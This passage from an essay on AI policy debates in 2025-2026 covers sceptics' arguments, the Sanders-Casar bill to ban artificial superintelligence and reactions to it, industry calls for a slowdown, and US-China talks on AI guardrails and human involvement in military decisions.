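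Both writers underestimated the technology. Salvaggio called it "hopelessly stupid" and attributed much of its apparent progress to tricks of presentation. Donovan described language models as bad at maths in December 2025, although an AI system had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Sceptics who are this wrong about what AI can do will struggle to persuade a committee that has seen the results. But their main arguments still hold, because an AI that is brilliant at mathematics can still be wrong about a benefits claim, and officials may trust it more because of its mathematical ability.

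Salvaggio's argument is also relevant to people who fear an AI takeover. A developer who overestimates a safety test makes the same kind of error as an official who overestimates a chatbot, and a sceptic might catch either error. But safety policy would need more than one kind of sceptic. Byrnes, who doubts language models but fears their successors, would ask a committee very different questions from Salvaggio's.

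### The ban bill of September 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

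Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. He thought that a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI would leave the United States behind, that the bill was naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and that it neglected present risks. He didn't argue that superintelligence was too far away to bother with. He was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and wanted a federal AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023.

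He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind both appeals. Aguirre proposed letting developers build more capable, general and autonomous systems only after they show an independent authority that they can control them. Although he calls language models an off-ramp, he wants much the same law as Aguirre.

OpenAI's leaders later moved in a similar direction. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree to limit how intelligent a superintelligence becomes and to put safeguards in place before each increase. Altman and Marcus disagree about nearly everything OpenAI makes, yet both would let development continue in steps that depend on safety. They differ importantly on who would judge the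 safeguards, because an agreement among companies does not by itself create an independent authority with the power to refuse.

Newport thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build a superintelligence, but he too wants somebody to intervene. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he compares OpenAI's hacking experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one of them wins a navigation contest. He argues that restraining the two companies wouldn't stop AI progress, because many impressive systems, such as those that study proteins, have little to do with language models. He doesn't say what form the intervention should take.

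How much the bill would prohibit depends on how good today's AI is. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models can already do this. If they are right, the bill would ban products that companies now use. Someone who thinks the models can't automate research would conclude that this clause bans much less, so doubt about current AI can make the bill look milder, although it didn't have that effect on Marcus.

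Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement. This would be easier to reconcile with Narayanan's position, since he names self-improvement as a possible exception to his view of AI as a normal technology. But programmers have used AI to help write AI software for years, so the sponsors would still have to define how much of this help counts as recursive self-improvement.

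People also disagree about enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports a November debate in which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. Max Hodak, who founded a company that makes brain implants, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". A person could share all of Hendrycks's fears and still agree with Hodak that a ban would require that much surveillance.

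### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips they use, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said a deal to slow down could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Sanders is more hopeful, and points out that Ronald Reagan reached one of those treaties with Mikhail Gorbachev.

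President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, but he discussed AI with China's Xi Jinping at the White House later that month. Axios reported that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The term is misleading because Trump had just told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", so the dialogue can cover chatbots and drones as well as machines that nobody has built.

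The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

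Both camps have reason to want that rule. People who think AI is unreliable want a person to catch its mistakes, and people who fear a takeover want to keep it from controlling weapons. They might disagree about what counts as taking part, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may catch few mistakes and prevent little. The governments have not settled that question either, and they did not include the commitment in any written statement released after the talks.
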